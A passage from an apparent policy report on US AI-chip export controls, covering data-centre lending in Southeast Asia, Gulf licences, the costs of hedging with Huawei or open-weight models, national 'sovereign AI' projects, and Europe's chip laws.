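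Nvidia has an interest in these projects going ahead. It has offered some customers financial guarantees and promises to rent computing power, which can reduce a lender's risk. Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders were cautious but not pulling out, because Asian data centres can still be lucrative. Bankers who earn fees from such loans may have a reason to sound optimistic, and two weeks is too short a time to tell whether they are right.

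Owners may be in a weaker position than lenders. Garcia Herrero reports that American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and were weighing sales of all four. CFi.CN reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has paused plans to list its shares in the United States. These owners are postponing sales of existing businesses, which by Campello and Kankanhalli's test suggests that they are uncertain, not just that they expect worse conditions. But buyers may also have lowered their offers, in which case a postponed sale is weak evidence of what the owner believes.

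### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to US officials about "trusted access for Singapore companies". A Singaporean developer that thinks these talks may succeed has good reason to wait, because the rule could change in its favour within months. Garekar expects the exemption for American companies to create a two-tier market in Singapore.

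Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks missing their accelerators. The discovery supports the US argument about diversion and may make it harder for honest Indonesian companies to get licences quickly.

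Serene Nah, who heads the American company Digital Realty in the region, said of the announcement, "It's still an interim rule." Her company has little reason to worry because the exemption for American groups covers it. Other companies have to consider that a revision could make the rule worse for them. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that members of Congress want to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

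There is hardly any evidence about Brazil. None of the six loans is for a Brazilian project, and press coverage usually mentions Brazil only as the fifth country on the list.

### The Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia, both US partners, had needed US licences for advanced accelerators since November 2023. Their companies were mainly waiting for permission under that requirement, which predated the Diffusion Rule. On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. That same week, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, with several hundred thousand accelerators over five years.

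The Commerce Department took six months to authorise purchases by the Gulf companies themselves. In November 2025 it allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, or a third of the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus's first stage. The American company Microsoft had received licences for its own data centres in the UAE two months earlier.

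The wait for licences may not have delayed the first stage. If it opens at the end of 2026, about 19 months will have passed since the announcement, and a large data centre can easily take that long to build. Later stages are more vulnerable to delay, because 35,000 chips would fill only 1.4% of the full campus and every further stage will need more licences. The Gulf states committed money anyway, but they had the backing of agreements between governments, so they are a poor guide to what a private developer in Johor would do without such an agreement.

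### Countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier

For four months in 2025, Poland, an ally, and Switzerland, a partner, faced a planned ceiling on chip imports, which never took effect. No developer appears to have publicly given it as a reason for cancelling or moving a project in either country. In February 2025, while the ceiling was still due to take effect, Microsoft announced it would invest about $700 million in Polish data centres.

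This is weak evidence that the ceiling did no harm. Microsoft could have applied for a general authorisation that was not open to Polish companies. Few developers in either country needed enough chips by May 2025 for the ceiling to stop them. If a developer postponed a decision from January to May, the four-month delay could be hard to distinguish from the usual delays over permits and power. The episode was too short and too mild to show how a lasting ceiling would affect investment.

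### Investment totals for 2025 and 2026

*America's AI chip rules keep changing*, an article in *Tom's Hardware*, describes the mood among investors a few months before the November rule. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told the publication that existing shipments looked broadly normal but that "the uncertainty is making plans in the future". A company might choose a country for its data centre and find a month or a year later that Washington had cut off the supply of chips. According to the article, some businesses were holding back investment altogether, while others were racing to make money before the rules changed again. It names no companies in either group and gives no idea of how many there were.

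South-East Asia still attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025, according to the same article. Reuters reports that borrowing for data centres across Asia and the Pacific rose 45% in 2026, which implies about $25 billion in 2025. Only 14 of the 336 days covered by the 2026 figure came after the latest revision took effect. The increase is therefore good evidence that the earlier revisions did not stop the boom, but almost no evidence about the effect of the latest one.

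The boom is also worldwide. 451 Research expects spending on data centre construction to rise from about $280 billion in 2026 to $330 billion in 2027, according to Traders Union's *S&P Global says data center ABS ratings remain steady*. In late November, South Korea, an ally outside the list of five, broke ground on a $90 billion, 2.4-gigawatt data centre, according to the site that published Faisal's article. Growth this strong could make a loss in the listed countries hard to detect.

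### How to isolate the effect of the rules

A better test would apply the trade studies' method to whole countries, comparing those that a rule affects with those that it does not, before and after each announcement. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in exposed countries) − (change in unexposed countries)

Two especially useful outcomes to measure would be the number of megawatts on which construction begins each quarter and the loan spread, which is the interest a borrower pays above a standard market rate. In an invented example, average spreads on data centre loans rise from 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points in the five listed countries after November 2026, and from 1.6 to 1.8 points in similar countries off the list. The estimated effect is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points, or $5 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. Lenders and data firms hold the real figures.

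The 2025 announcements would suit this method well. Under the Diffusion Rule, announced in January, Poland and Malaysia faced ceilings but Germany and Japan did not, and in May the administration removed the threat. If investors cared only about the ceilings, spreads in the middle tier should have risen in January and returned to their old level after May. A remaining gap would suggest that investors still feared another change, which is what S&P's analysts predict for South-East Asia. The March 2026 draft would be less useful because it applied to almost every country, leaving hardly any for comparison.

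To separate the effect of the licence requirement from that of losing Chinese tenants, a researcher could compare a Malaysian and an American operator in Johor, Malaysia, neither with Chinese customers. Both draw power from the same grid, but since November only the Malaysian operator has needed a licence. If the spread on its loans rose more than the American operator's, the licence would be the likely reason. The two may differ in other ways, such as the strength of their parent companies, so the test would need many pairs and data on several years of earlier loans.

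Loan spreads are a seriously flawed measure because they exist only for loans that are made. If banks turned away the riskiest borrowers, average spreads could stay flat or even fall while investment dropped. Nvidia's guarantees would also hide some of the risk. A researcher would therefore have to count loans that lenders delayed or abandoned, which usually become public only when somebody tells a journalist.

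The dates and country groups also make the effect hard to measure. Some lenders may have raised their prices after press reports in July 2025 about limits on Malaysia and Thailand, more than a year before the rule. Lenders in unlisted countries may also have raised theirs for fear that their country would be listed next, which would make the measured difference too small. Projects that moved from listed to unlisted countries would make it too large. With only five listed countries, one unusual event, such as the Megaspeed case, could determine the result.

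A researcher also could not combine the published totals for data-centre borrowing, because they must cover different kinds of debt. Natixis counted $48 billion of syndicated loans, which several banks share, for South-East Asian data centres since 2023. Bloomberg's total for all of Asia and the Pacific over roughly the same period is about $49 billion, but Reuters' figures imply about $62 billion for the same region in 2025 and 2026 alone.

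No such study of the chip rules seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It would be too early to study the November rule this way, since a developer that gave up a site that month might not have started building until late 2027. Garcia Herrero suggests watching measures that would change sooner, including rental prices for accelerators, Malaysia's imports of servers, cancelled leases, and whether American cloud companies take over space that Chinese tenants leave. Server imports could fall within months, but the import figures alone would not show whether this was because Chinese customers had left, BIS was slow to issue licences, or developers had lost confidence in the rules.

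## Do allies diversify their suppliers, and is it worth the cost?

A country that worries about losing American chips or models can pay for a second supplier, which economists call hedging. Like fire insurance, this adds a yearly cost but reduces the loss if the United States cuts the country off.

Suppose a country spends $1 billion a year on computing power and moves 20% of that to a supplier that charges 25% more. The backup costs an extra $50 million a year. If having the backup would save the country $500 million in a year without American supplies, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 50/500, or 10%. The saving can exceed the price of the backup computing power because the country would reserve it for its most essential work, such as running hospitals or paying pensions.

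Based on the record since 2022, the probability of an adverse change in US rules in any given year is 38% for Malaysia and 21% for Poland. Those probabilities look high enough to justify the cost of diversifying suppliers, but none of the changes they are based on cut off either country's access to chips. The Diffusion Rule's ceilings never took effect, and BIS may grant many of the licences that Malaysian companies now need.

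The length of a cut-off matters as much as its probability. After the US government's order of June 2026, the more widely used of Anthropic's two withdrawn models was offline for 19 days. A backup that saves $500 million in a year-long cut-off would save about $26 million in 19 days, so the country would need nearly two such interruptions a year to recover the backup's $50 million cost. A ban on buying chips does less damage at first, because installed chips keep working. If they last five years and the country replaces a fifth of them each year, a one-year ban reduces its capacity by a fifth and prevents any growth it had planned for that year.

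The backup is also useless if the same order stops both suppliers. If that happened in four out of five cut-offs, the backup would save an average of only $100 million per cut-off, and the chance of a cut-off needed to break even would rise to 50%.

Buying from some suppliers may make a cut-off more likely, because the US government objects to them. Suppose a cut-off would cost the country $1 billion without a second supplier and $500 million with one, and the chance of a cut-off is 20% a year. If the second supplier adds $50 million a year in premiums, it lowers the average yearly cost from $200 million to $150 million. But if US objections to that supplier raised the chance of a cut-off to 30%, the average cost would be $200 million again.

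### Why a dominant supplier is hard to replace

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why the second supplier tends to be worse. In their model, one dominant country provides a service that works better the more countries use it. Their main example is international payments, where each bank wants to join the system that other banks already use. Every country can build its own version, but it works less well because only domestic companies use it. AI chips are similar in some ways. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells thousands or millions, and programmers mostly learn the software for the chips that most buyers have.

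In this model, the dominant country's power over another country is how much better off that country is with access than without it. If American chips are worth $3 billion a year to a country and its next-best option is worth $1 billion, the United States can demand concessions worth up to $2 billion a year before the country would rather give up the chips. Raising the value of the next-best option to $2 billion would reduce that limit to $1 billion, even if the country never used it.

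Governments in the model foresee these demands and act first by subsidising a domestic alternative or restricting use of the foreign service. In the simplest version, every country ends up relying only on its own system. All of them would have been better off if the dominant country had made no threats and nobody had prepared for any.

The waste arises because each government ignores the cost its decision imposes on the others. Suppose ten countries each move some of their spending to a domestic alternative. Each pays $40 million for security worth $60 million, but its move also costs each of the other nine $5 million because the shared system loses scale. Every country gains $20 million from its own decision and loses $45 million from the others' decisions, so all ten end up $25 million worse off. As countries leave, the shared system becomes less attractive to those that remain. Clayton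 and colleagues called this a "fragmentation doom loop" in a 2024 version of the paper.

Chips probably would not fragment to this extent. In the simple model, complete separation is the best policy partly because the dominant country takes all the gains it can, which leaves others little reason to stay. Allies that buy accelerators at the market price keep a large part of the gains, although the United States has also asked for concessions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access. The model also assumes that every country has a usable domestic alternative, which almost no ally has for accelerators. And while demand for chips exceeds supply, an ally that buys fewer does not raise the price for the rest, because another buyer takes its place.

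The model's other main result is more encouraging for a country on a budget. A small alternative source can remove much of the dominant supplier's power. In the kind of production function that Clayton and colleagues use, losing a supplier that accounts for a share s of spending on an input multiplies the cost of that input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

where ε measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier's product for another's. With ε = 3, chosen for illustration, losing a supplier with a 95% share makes the input 4.5 times as expensive. At an 85% share the figure is 2.6 times, and at 75% it is 2.0 times. The first ten-point reduction in the supplier's share removes more than half of the cost increase, and the next ten points remove about a third of what is left.

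How much a country should diversify depends on how much each additional step would save. In the opening example, suppose that moving the first $100 million to other suppliers would save the country $400 million in a cut-off year, and moving the second $100 million would save another $100 million. Each step costs $25 million a year, so the first is worthwhile if the annual chance of a cut-off is above about 6%, but the second only if it is above 25%. A government that puts the risk at 10% should therefore move only the first $100 million, half the amount in the original plan.

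Clayton and colleagues measured American power in finance, where the United States and its partners often control more than 80% or 90% of supply, but not in AI chips. They explain the result by noting that if one country controls 85% of an input, the remaining 15% alone may be enough to supply a medium-sized economy. That holds only if the alternative supplier has spare capacity and few other countries turn to it at the same time.

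### Chinese accelerators outside China

The foreign direct product rule covers nearly every advanced accelerator made outside the United States, so only Chinese chips offer much protection against a refused US licence. The best known are Huawei's Ascend chips.

Malaysia came closest to buying Chinese chips. On 7 September 2026, Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a RM2 billion ($494 million) national AI project. State-linked Telekom Malaysia runs the project, which aims to keep sensitive government data in the country. Choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have officially picked Chinese accelerators over American ones, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a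 Ukrainian translation of the report.

Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a national AI project but had announced no choice of supplier, and the number of chips was unclear, according to Wang (2026) in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* went further than these facts when it described the plan as "marking" the first case of a government opting for Chinese chips.

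The plan also came two months before the November rule, so it cannot have been a response to that rule. Malaysian companies could still import American chips without a licence at the time, although they had reason to expect limits. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. The plan's budget is less than 2% of the data centre and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

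Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centres in Egypt, a designated US ally, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. On published specifications, Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best in mid-2026, so 2,008 Ascends might provide as much computing power as 250 to 400 Nvidia chips. That is a tiny order by the standards of the Gulf, where the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia chips for a single company.

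Egypt may have gained from Huawei's bid without buying anything. As in Clayton and colleagues' model, a better fallback helps a country negotiate even if the country never uses it. Washington might not have made an offer to such a small customer if Huawei had stayed away. Few countries can rely on this tactic, because it works only if the US government cares more about keeping Huawei out than about punishing a government that invites it in. Trump administration officials had warned against buying the chips that Malaysia was considering.

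Huawei had not yet made a bid in Latin America by June 2026. Its regional cloud chief said only that it was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

### Is the alternative to American chips no chips at all?

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. If he is right, a country that loses access to American chips would have no alternative supplier, and its threats to buy from China would not be credible. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so he may have a professional stake in the controls, but his claim about supply can be checked.

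China's own companies want Huawei's chips. The AI company DeepSeek was reportedly ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for one data centre in Inner Mongolia, at a cost of about $2.56 billion. The exact number is uncertain because the source, AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), is a newsletter relaying a Taiwanese news site. If the number is roughly right, Huawei could fill Egypt's order with a little over 1% of DeepSeek's order.

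Malaysia's project would be harder to supply. At DeepSeek's price of $16,000 a chip, the project's entire $494 million budget would buy about 31,000 Ascends, a fifth of DeepSeek's order. The real number would be lower, since the budget also has to cover other things. Huawei could deliver that many, though Chinese customers might have to wait longer.

McGuire's objection holds for a large commercial site, where no ally could replace American supply at any price. A one-gigawatt data centre can power about 500,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, at two kilowatts each. Matching them would take 2.5 million to 4 million of Huawei's chips, or 16 to 25 orders the size of DeepSeek's.

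Huawei can therefore supply some chips to the first few governments that ask, but almost none to everyone else. Bloomberg reports that the company wants a foothold in data centres from South-East Asia to the Middle East, which gives it a reason to serve those few. Its early foreign customers may get better terms and faster delivery than later ones.

US policy also affects how many chips China can make. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that the November 2026 rule restored restrictions that stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. He also expected Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. It would ban exports to China of an entire class of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. If these measures work, Chinese AI chips will become scarcer just as more countries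 have a reason to want them. If they fail, Huawei's output may grow during the life of a building that a developer starts now.

The premium would probably also be higher than the 25% in the opening example, because weaker chips need more electricity and buildings to do the same work. If Chinese computing power cost twice as much, moving $200 million of spending would cost another $200 million a year, and the break-even chance of a cut-off would be 40%. The historical rate of adverse changes is 38%, so even a Malaysian official who expected every such change to be a complete cut-off would not buy that insurance.

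A country without new chips can still get more out of its old ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, training a model of the same quality would take about 35% as much computing power a year later. The country would keep falling behind the leaders but could still improve the services it already runs.

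### American alternatives to Nvidia

Most buyers that want a second source of accelerators choose another American company, such as AMD, Intel or Cerebras. France added 112 AMD accelerators to its national supercomputer, Adastra, for €25 million. The machine is already running, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

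A second American vendor protects a buyer if Nvidia raises its prices, delivers late or drops a product. It gives hardly any protection against export restrictions from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because BIS rules apply to all American vendors and almost any cut-off that stopped the first supplier would also stop the second.

Commercial shortages are common enough to justify some of this spending anyway. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). If a leading AI company had to do that, a smaller buyer in an allied country could easily face a long wait for supply. But a government that buys AMD chips for this reason should not count them as protection against US export restrictions.

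### Who runs the data centres?

A company that operates a data centre must obey the laws of both its home country and the country where the data centre is located. So even if a government pays for machines on its own soil, a foreign government can have some legal power over them when a foreign company runs them.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56% of the value. Domestic companies, not counting Chinese companies in China, operated projects worth 11% of the total.

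These figures are rough because Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. The American share was about 75% among projects with known operators, but could be from 48% to 84% of the total. They also put the share under foreign operators at about 53%, but this seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without those companies, the share is about 49%.

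The researchers began with an AI search tool and relied on news reports and government announcements, so they probably missed secret projects and many Chinese ones. They also used investment as a stand-in for computing power. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, so the study shows how dependent other countries were before most of the revisions, but not whether the revisions changed anything.

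Choosing a local operator would have done little to reduce dependence on American-designed chips, since every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used them. Since November 2026, replacing an American operator in Malaysia or Thailand has also made it harder to get chips, because only American companies are exempt from the licence requirement. If a Thai ministry has its own company run its servers, it gains control over its data and staff but needs a licence for each new batch of chips. If it hires an American company, it avoids the licence, but US authorities can give orders to its operator.

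### Open-weight models and the order of June 2026

Models are easier to replace than chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and neither the developer nor its government can switch off that copy.

After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, European politicians called for more independence. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said more mildly that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. A Dutch and a French member of the European Parliament criticised the American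 action, and one of them, Bart Groothuis, called for European open-weight models.

Few of these statements led directly to spending. The European Commission proposed a technology sovereignty package that month, and Canada published a national AI strategy promising more choice of tools, but officials must have drafted most of each before the order. AI Frontiers adds that the European Union had scaled down its plans for large AI computing centres and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud computing and AI.

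Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the Anthropic order when it announced that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier. The switch would reduce France's dependence on American software, but not on American models or chips. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the American company Corridor, said that firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American companies offering open-weight models. He did not name the firms, so it is hard to say how many signed or how much they paid.

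The order did limited economic damage, partly because customers had alternatives. A week into the interruption, AI Frontiers pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available with comparable capabilities, and that open models were only months behind. Having a second American vendor helped in this case because the order applied to one company. Having a second cloud provider did not help. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, since the licence requirement applied to the company that made the models.

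An open model can be a good substitute for some jobs but not others. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed one attempt in ten, while the strongest American model completed six or seven. A bank that uses AI to test its own defences would notice the difference. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary customers.

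Keeping such a model in reserve costs little. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running it requires at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more to serve many users at once. A government that already owns a few hundred accelerators could keep essential services going after losing access to every hosted American model, as long as its staff had practised switching to the reserve model.

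Open models also carry political risks. China could stop its companies from publishing future versions, and reports in July suggested that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association of small technology companies and a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta separately defended open models in public. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of models they have lawfully obtained, and machines that can run them, rather than assume they can download the models later. Governments must also test the models, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and governments may know little about how the developer trained them.

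### How many national AI projects use American technology?

The CNAS index counts government-backed projects that aim to give a country more control over AI and have received substantial public money or other support. The August 2026 version, with data up to June, contains 184 projects in 67 countries. About 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres, and 32% involve models.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Roughly half of all the tracked projects therefore have an American partner. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and the real share is probably higher because many projects have not said which accelerators they use.

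Even "sovereign" AI projects can rely heavily on American technology. Abu Dhabi's government sponsors a "sovereign AI cloud", but Oracle, an American company, runs it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The cloud lets the emirate's ministries keep data inside the country, but it would be of little help if the United States cut off the supply of either company's products.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in the April version of the index to 37% in August. A project without a foreign partner can still use foreign chips, so the rise might not mean that governments are becoming more independent. For example, the index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a model from a group led by SK Telecom, but the group trained it on as many as 1,536 Nvidia H200s.

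Countries have gone further towards independence with models. About 40% of the model projects now train from scratch, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), partly because governments fear losing access to foreign providers. Most of these models are small, and all are well behind the leaders, but some are useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one from Meta. Among the projects that build on somebody else's model and disclose which one, Meta's Llama is still the most common choice. Alibaba's Qwen, which hardly any government used before 2025, is now used in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE.

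It is unclear how much the changing US rules contributed. Governments also want jobs, better support for their languages and control over sensitive data. The number of projects they launched fell from 51 in the second half of 2025 to 41 in the first half of 2026, when the Commerce Department drafted and withdrew its worldwide licensing rule. The data end less than three weeks after the Anthropic order and well before the November rule.

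The investment totals are even less informative. CNAS attributes nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment to the UAE and Japan, but its totals combine plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. Judging by the projects whose stage is known, governments seem to have mostly paid for American hardware and their own models, while projects using Chinese chips are still only proposals.

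| Case | How far it has got | Protection against a US cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips for Malaysia | Under consideration in September 2026 | Considerable, if Huawei delivers |
| Huawei chips for Egypt | Huawei has bid; a US counter-offer is in preparation | Considerable for a small project |
| Huawei chips in Latin America | Huawei is considering it | None yet |
| AMD chips in France | Running | Very little |
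| Oracle cloud in Abu Dhabi | Running | Very little |
| A.X K1 in South Korea | Running | Good for the model, none for new chips |
| Apertus in Switzerland | In use | Good for the model, none for new chips |
| Companies' backup contracts for open models | Reported, but without names | Depends on who runs the model and where |

### What $50 million a year could buy

A government with $50 million a year, like the one in the opening example, has better uses for the money than a second chip supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building its own facility to run models for government and essential services would cost a country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a team to test and operate such systems costs tens of millions a year.

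Suppose the government builds a $100 million facility and replaces it after five years, at $20 million a year before interest. Adapting two models could add $10 million a year and staff $20 million, bringing the total to $50 million a year. If this saved $500 million in a year without hosted American models, the plan would break even at a 10% yearly chance of a cut-off, the same as before. But the government would not have to depend on Huawei's delivery times or risk a dispute with Washington over Chinese chips, and it would get some use from the facility every year, even without a cut-off.

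This plan protects much better against an order like the one in June 2026 than against a lasting ban on chips. The facility would almost certainly contain American accelerators. They would keep running after a ban, but the government would need BIS's permission to replace them after about five years.

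## Do unstable rules lead allies to build their own chips?

A government that wants to replace its accelerators without BIS approval needs a chip that US rules do not cover, and no friendly country is close to making one. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and India all have programmes to design or manufacture advanced chips, but they started the main ones before the United States restricted sales to any friendly country. The factories they are paying for will run on American machines. Unstable US rules have had some influence since 2025, mainly in the European Union, where they are one of several reasons given for a new chip law.

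### How companies make an accelerator

Engineers first decide what the chip should do, then use design software to turn those requirements into a layout of billions of transistors and to check that it will work. A factory prints the layout onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern and add new material. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, on a base that connects them.

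Few companies can do any of this at the most advanced level. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies its proposed chip law. Manufacturers label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips.

| Stage | Who controls it | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Design | American companies, above all Nvidia | US vendors sold 96% of AI chips bought in the EU in 2024 |
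| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | About 80% of world sales |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Only source of the machines needed below 7nm |
| Wafer-making machines in general | US, Japanese and South Korean companies | About 40%, 28% and 24% of the market |
| Fabrication for outside customers at 7nm and below | TSMC and Samsung | Taiwan 77% and South Korea 23% of capacity in 2023 |
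| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | These three dominate the market |
| Packaging | TSMC, for the most advanced AI chips | Reported sold out into 2026 |

Allies control several of these stages and some of the materials. Japanese companies make about 90% of the light-sensitive coatings and 93% of the blank masks for the most advanced lithography. A country that controls such a bottleneck can threaten to retaliate if it loses access to American chips, and making that threat is much cheaper than developing an accelerator. The threat is limited because the bottlenecks depend on one another. For example, ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego.

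### Why an ally's own chip can need an American licence

The South Korean company Rebellions designs the REBEL-Quad accelerator. Samsung makes it in South Korea with South Korean memory, so it is about as close as any ally has come to a domestic accelerator. According to its published specifications, it performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 16,000, slightly more than an H100's and over three times the level at which BIS's strictest controls begin.

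Samsung's factory depends on American machines, so the foreign direct product rule brings the Rebellions chip made there under US export law. A data centre in Seoul can still buy the chip without a licence, because BIS does not currently require one for ordinary sales in South Korea. But a Malaysian company would need BIS's permission to import it, just as it would for an Nvidia chip. If BIS extended the licence requirement to South Korea, Rebellions might need permission to supply its domestic customers.

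Replacing some of the American parts would not help, since the November 2026 rule sets no minimum share of American content. A designer could make a slower chip that stays below BIS's limits, but cutting a fast chip into smaller pieces may not be enough, because BIS also limits performance relative to the chip's area. Alternatively, the designer could avoid American design software and machines altogether.

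Siemens EDA, one of the three leading suppliers of chip design software, is European-owned. But the European Commission points out that most of what it sells derives from Mentor Graphics, an American company that Siemens bought, and is therefore potentially subject to US export controls. The main Chinese supplier, Empyrean, mostly serves Chinese customers, and open-source tools cannot yet handle a leading-edge design from start to finish.

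BIS has already used this dependence against China. In May 2025 it required licences to supply design software to Chinese customers, then dropped the requirement about six weeks later. The Commission warns that restricting Europe's access in a similar way would severely limit its ability to design advanced chips. European designers would be affected within months, whereas a ban on buying accelerators would leave existing data centres running.

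### Europe's two chip laws

The EU proposed its first Chips Act in February 2022, and the law took effect in September 2023. It was meant to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. According to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), the results have been mixed, and the EU still accounts for less than 10% of world production.

Estimates of the investment attracted by the European Chips Act differ because they count different stages. Companies have announced or planned about €80 billion of manufacturing projects, and governments and investors have committed over €52 billion. Projects formally approved for state aid total just over €33 billion, according to the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. The Commission expects Europe's share of wafer capacity to stay at about 8% until 2030 even if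 every project goes ahead, because other regions are expanding too.

Hardly any of this money will go toward making accelerators. The largest new plant, a TSMC joint venture in Dresden, will first make 28nm and 22nm chips, mostly for carmakers and other industrial customers, and later 16nm and 12nm chips. Intel makes more advanced chips in Ireland, but only for itself, and in 2025 it abandoned a planned factory in Magdeburg. The EU therefore still has no factory that makes chips below 10nm for outside designers.

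European chip designers depend on factories in Asia. The European Processor Initiative, which began in 2018, led to Rhea1, a general-purpose processor for supercomputers. The French company SiPearl designed it, and TSMC manufactures it. DARE, a project that began in March 2025 with €240 million for its first phase, is developing three chips, including an AI accelerator. They are based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor executes. Nobody can withdraw the right to use RISC-V, but DARE's engineers will still need design software and a factory.

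The proposed successor, Chips Act 2.0, goes further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the highest priority to a plant that would combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, partly to make AI chips. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. The Parliament and national governments still have to approve the law, and by early June the Commission had not said how much money it would get, according to Science|Business. The European Committee of the Regions' *Chips Act 2.0* reports that debate was continuing when regional and local representatives adopted their recommendations on 2 December.

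The plan's success could depend on funding. A leading-edge factory can cost $20 billion to $30 billion, and building one in South Korea costs roughly half as much as in the EU. The European Commission says the plan would need an EU chip budget at least ten times the present one. It estimates that €40 billion of public and private money, a figure it calls illustrative, would bring manufacturers an extra €6.6 billion to €11.5 billion in revenue a year.

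A new factory also needs customers. European companies earn less than 1% of the world revenue of firms that design chips and have others make them, so a European factory would get few local orders. The Commission wants public data centres to buy the first European accelerators. Reserving 5% of the capacity of five planned 100-megawatt "AI gigafactories" for European chips would provide 25 megawatts, which could power about 25,000 chips at the Commission's estimate of one kilowatt each. That would be enough to give a start-up its first serious order, but it would fill only 2.5% of a one-gigawatt site.

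### Japan's Rapidus

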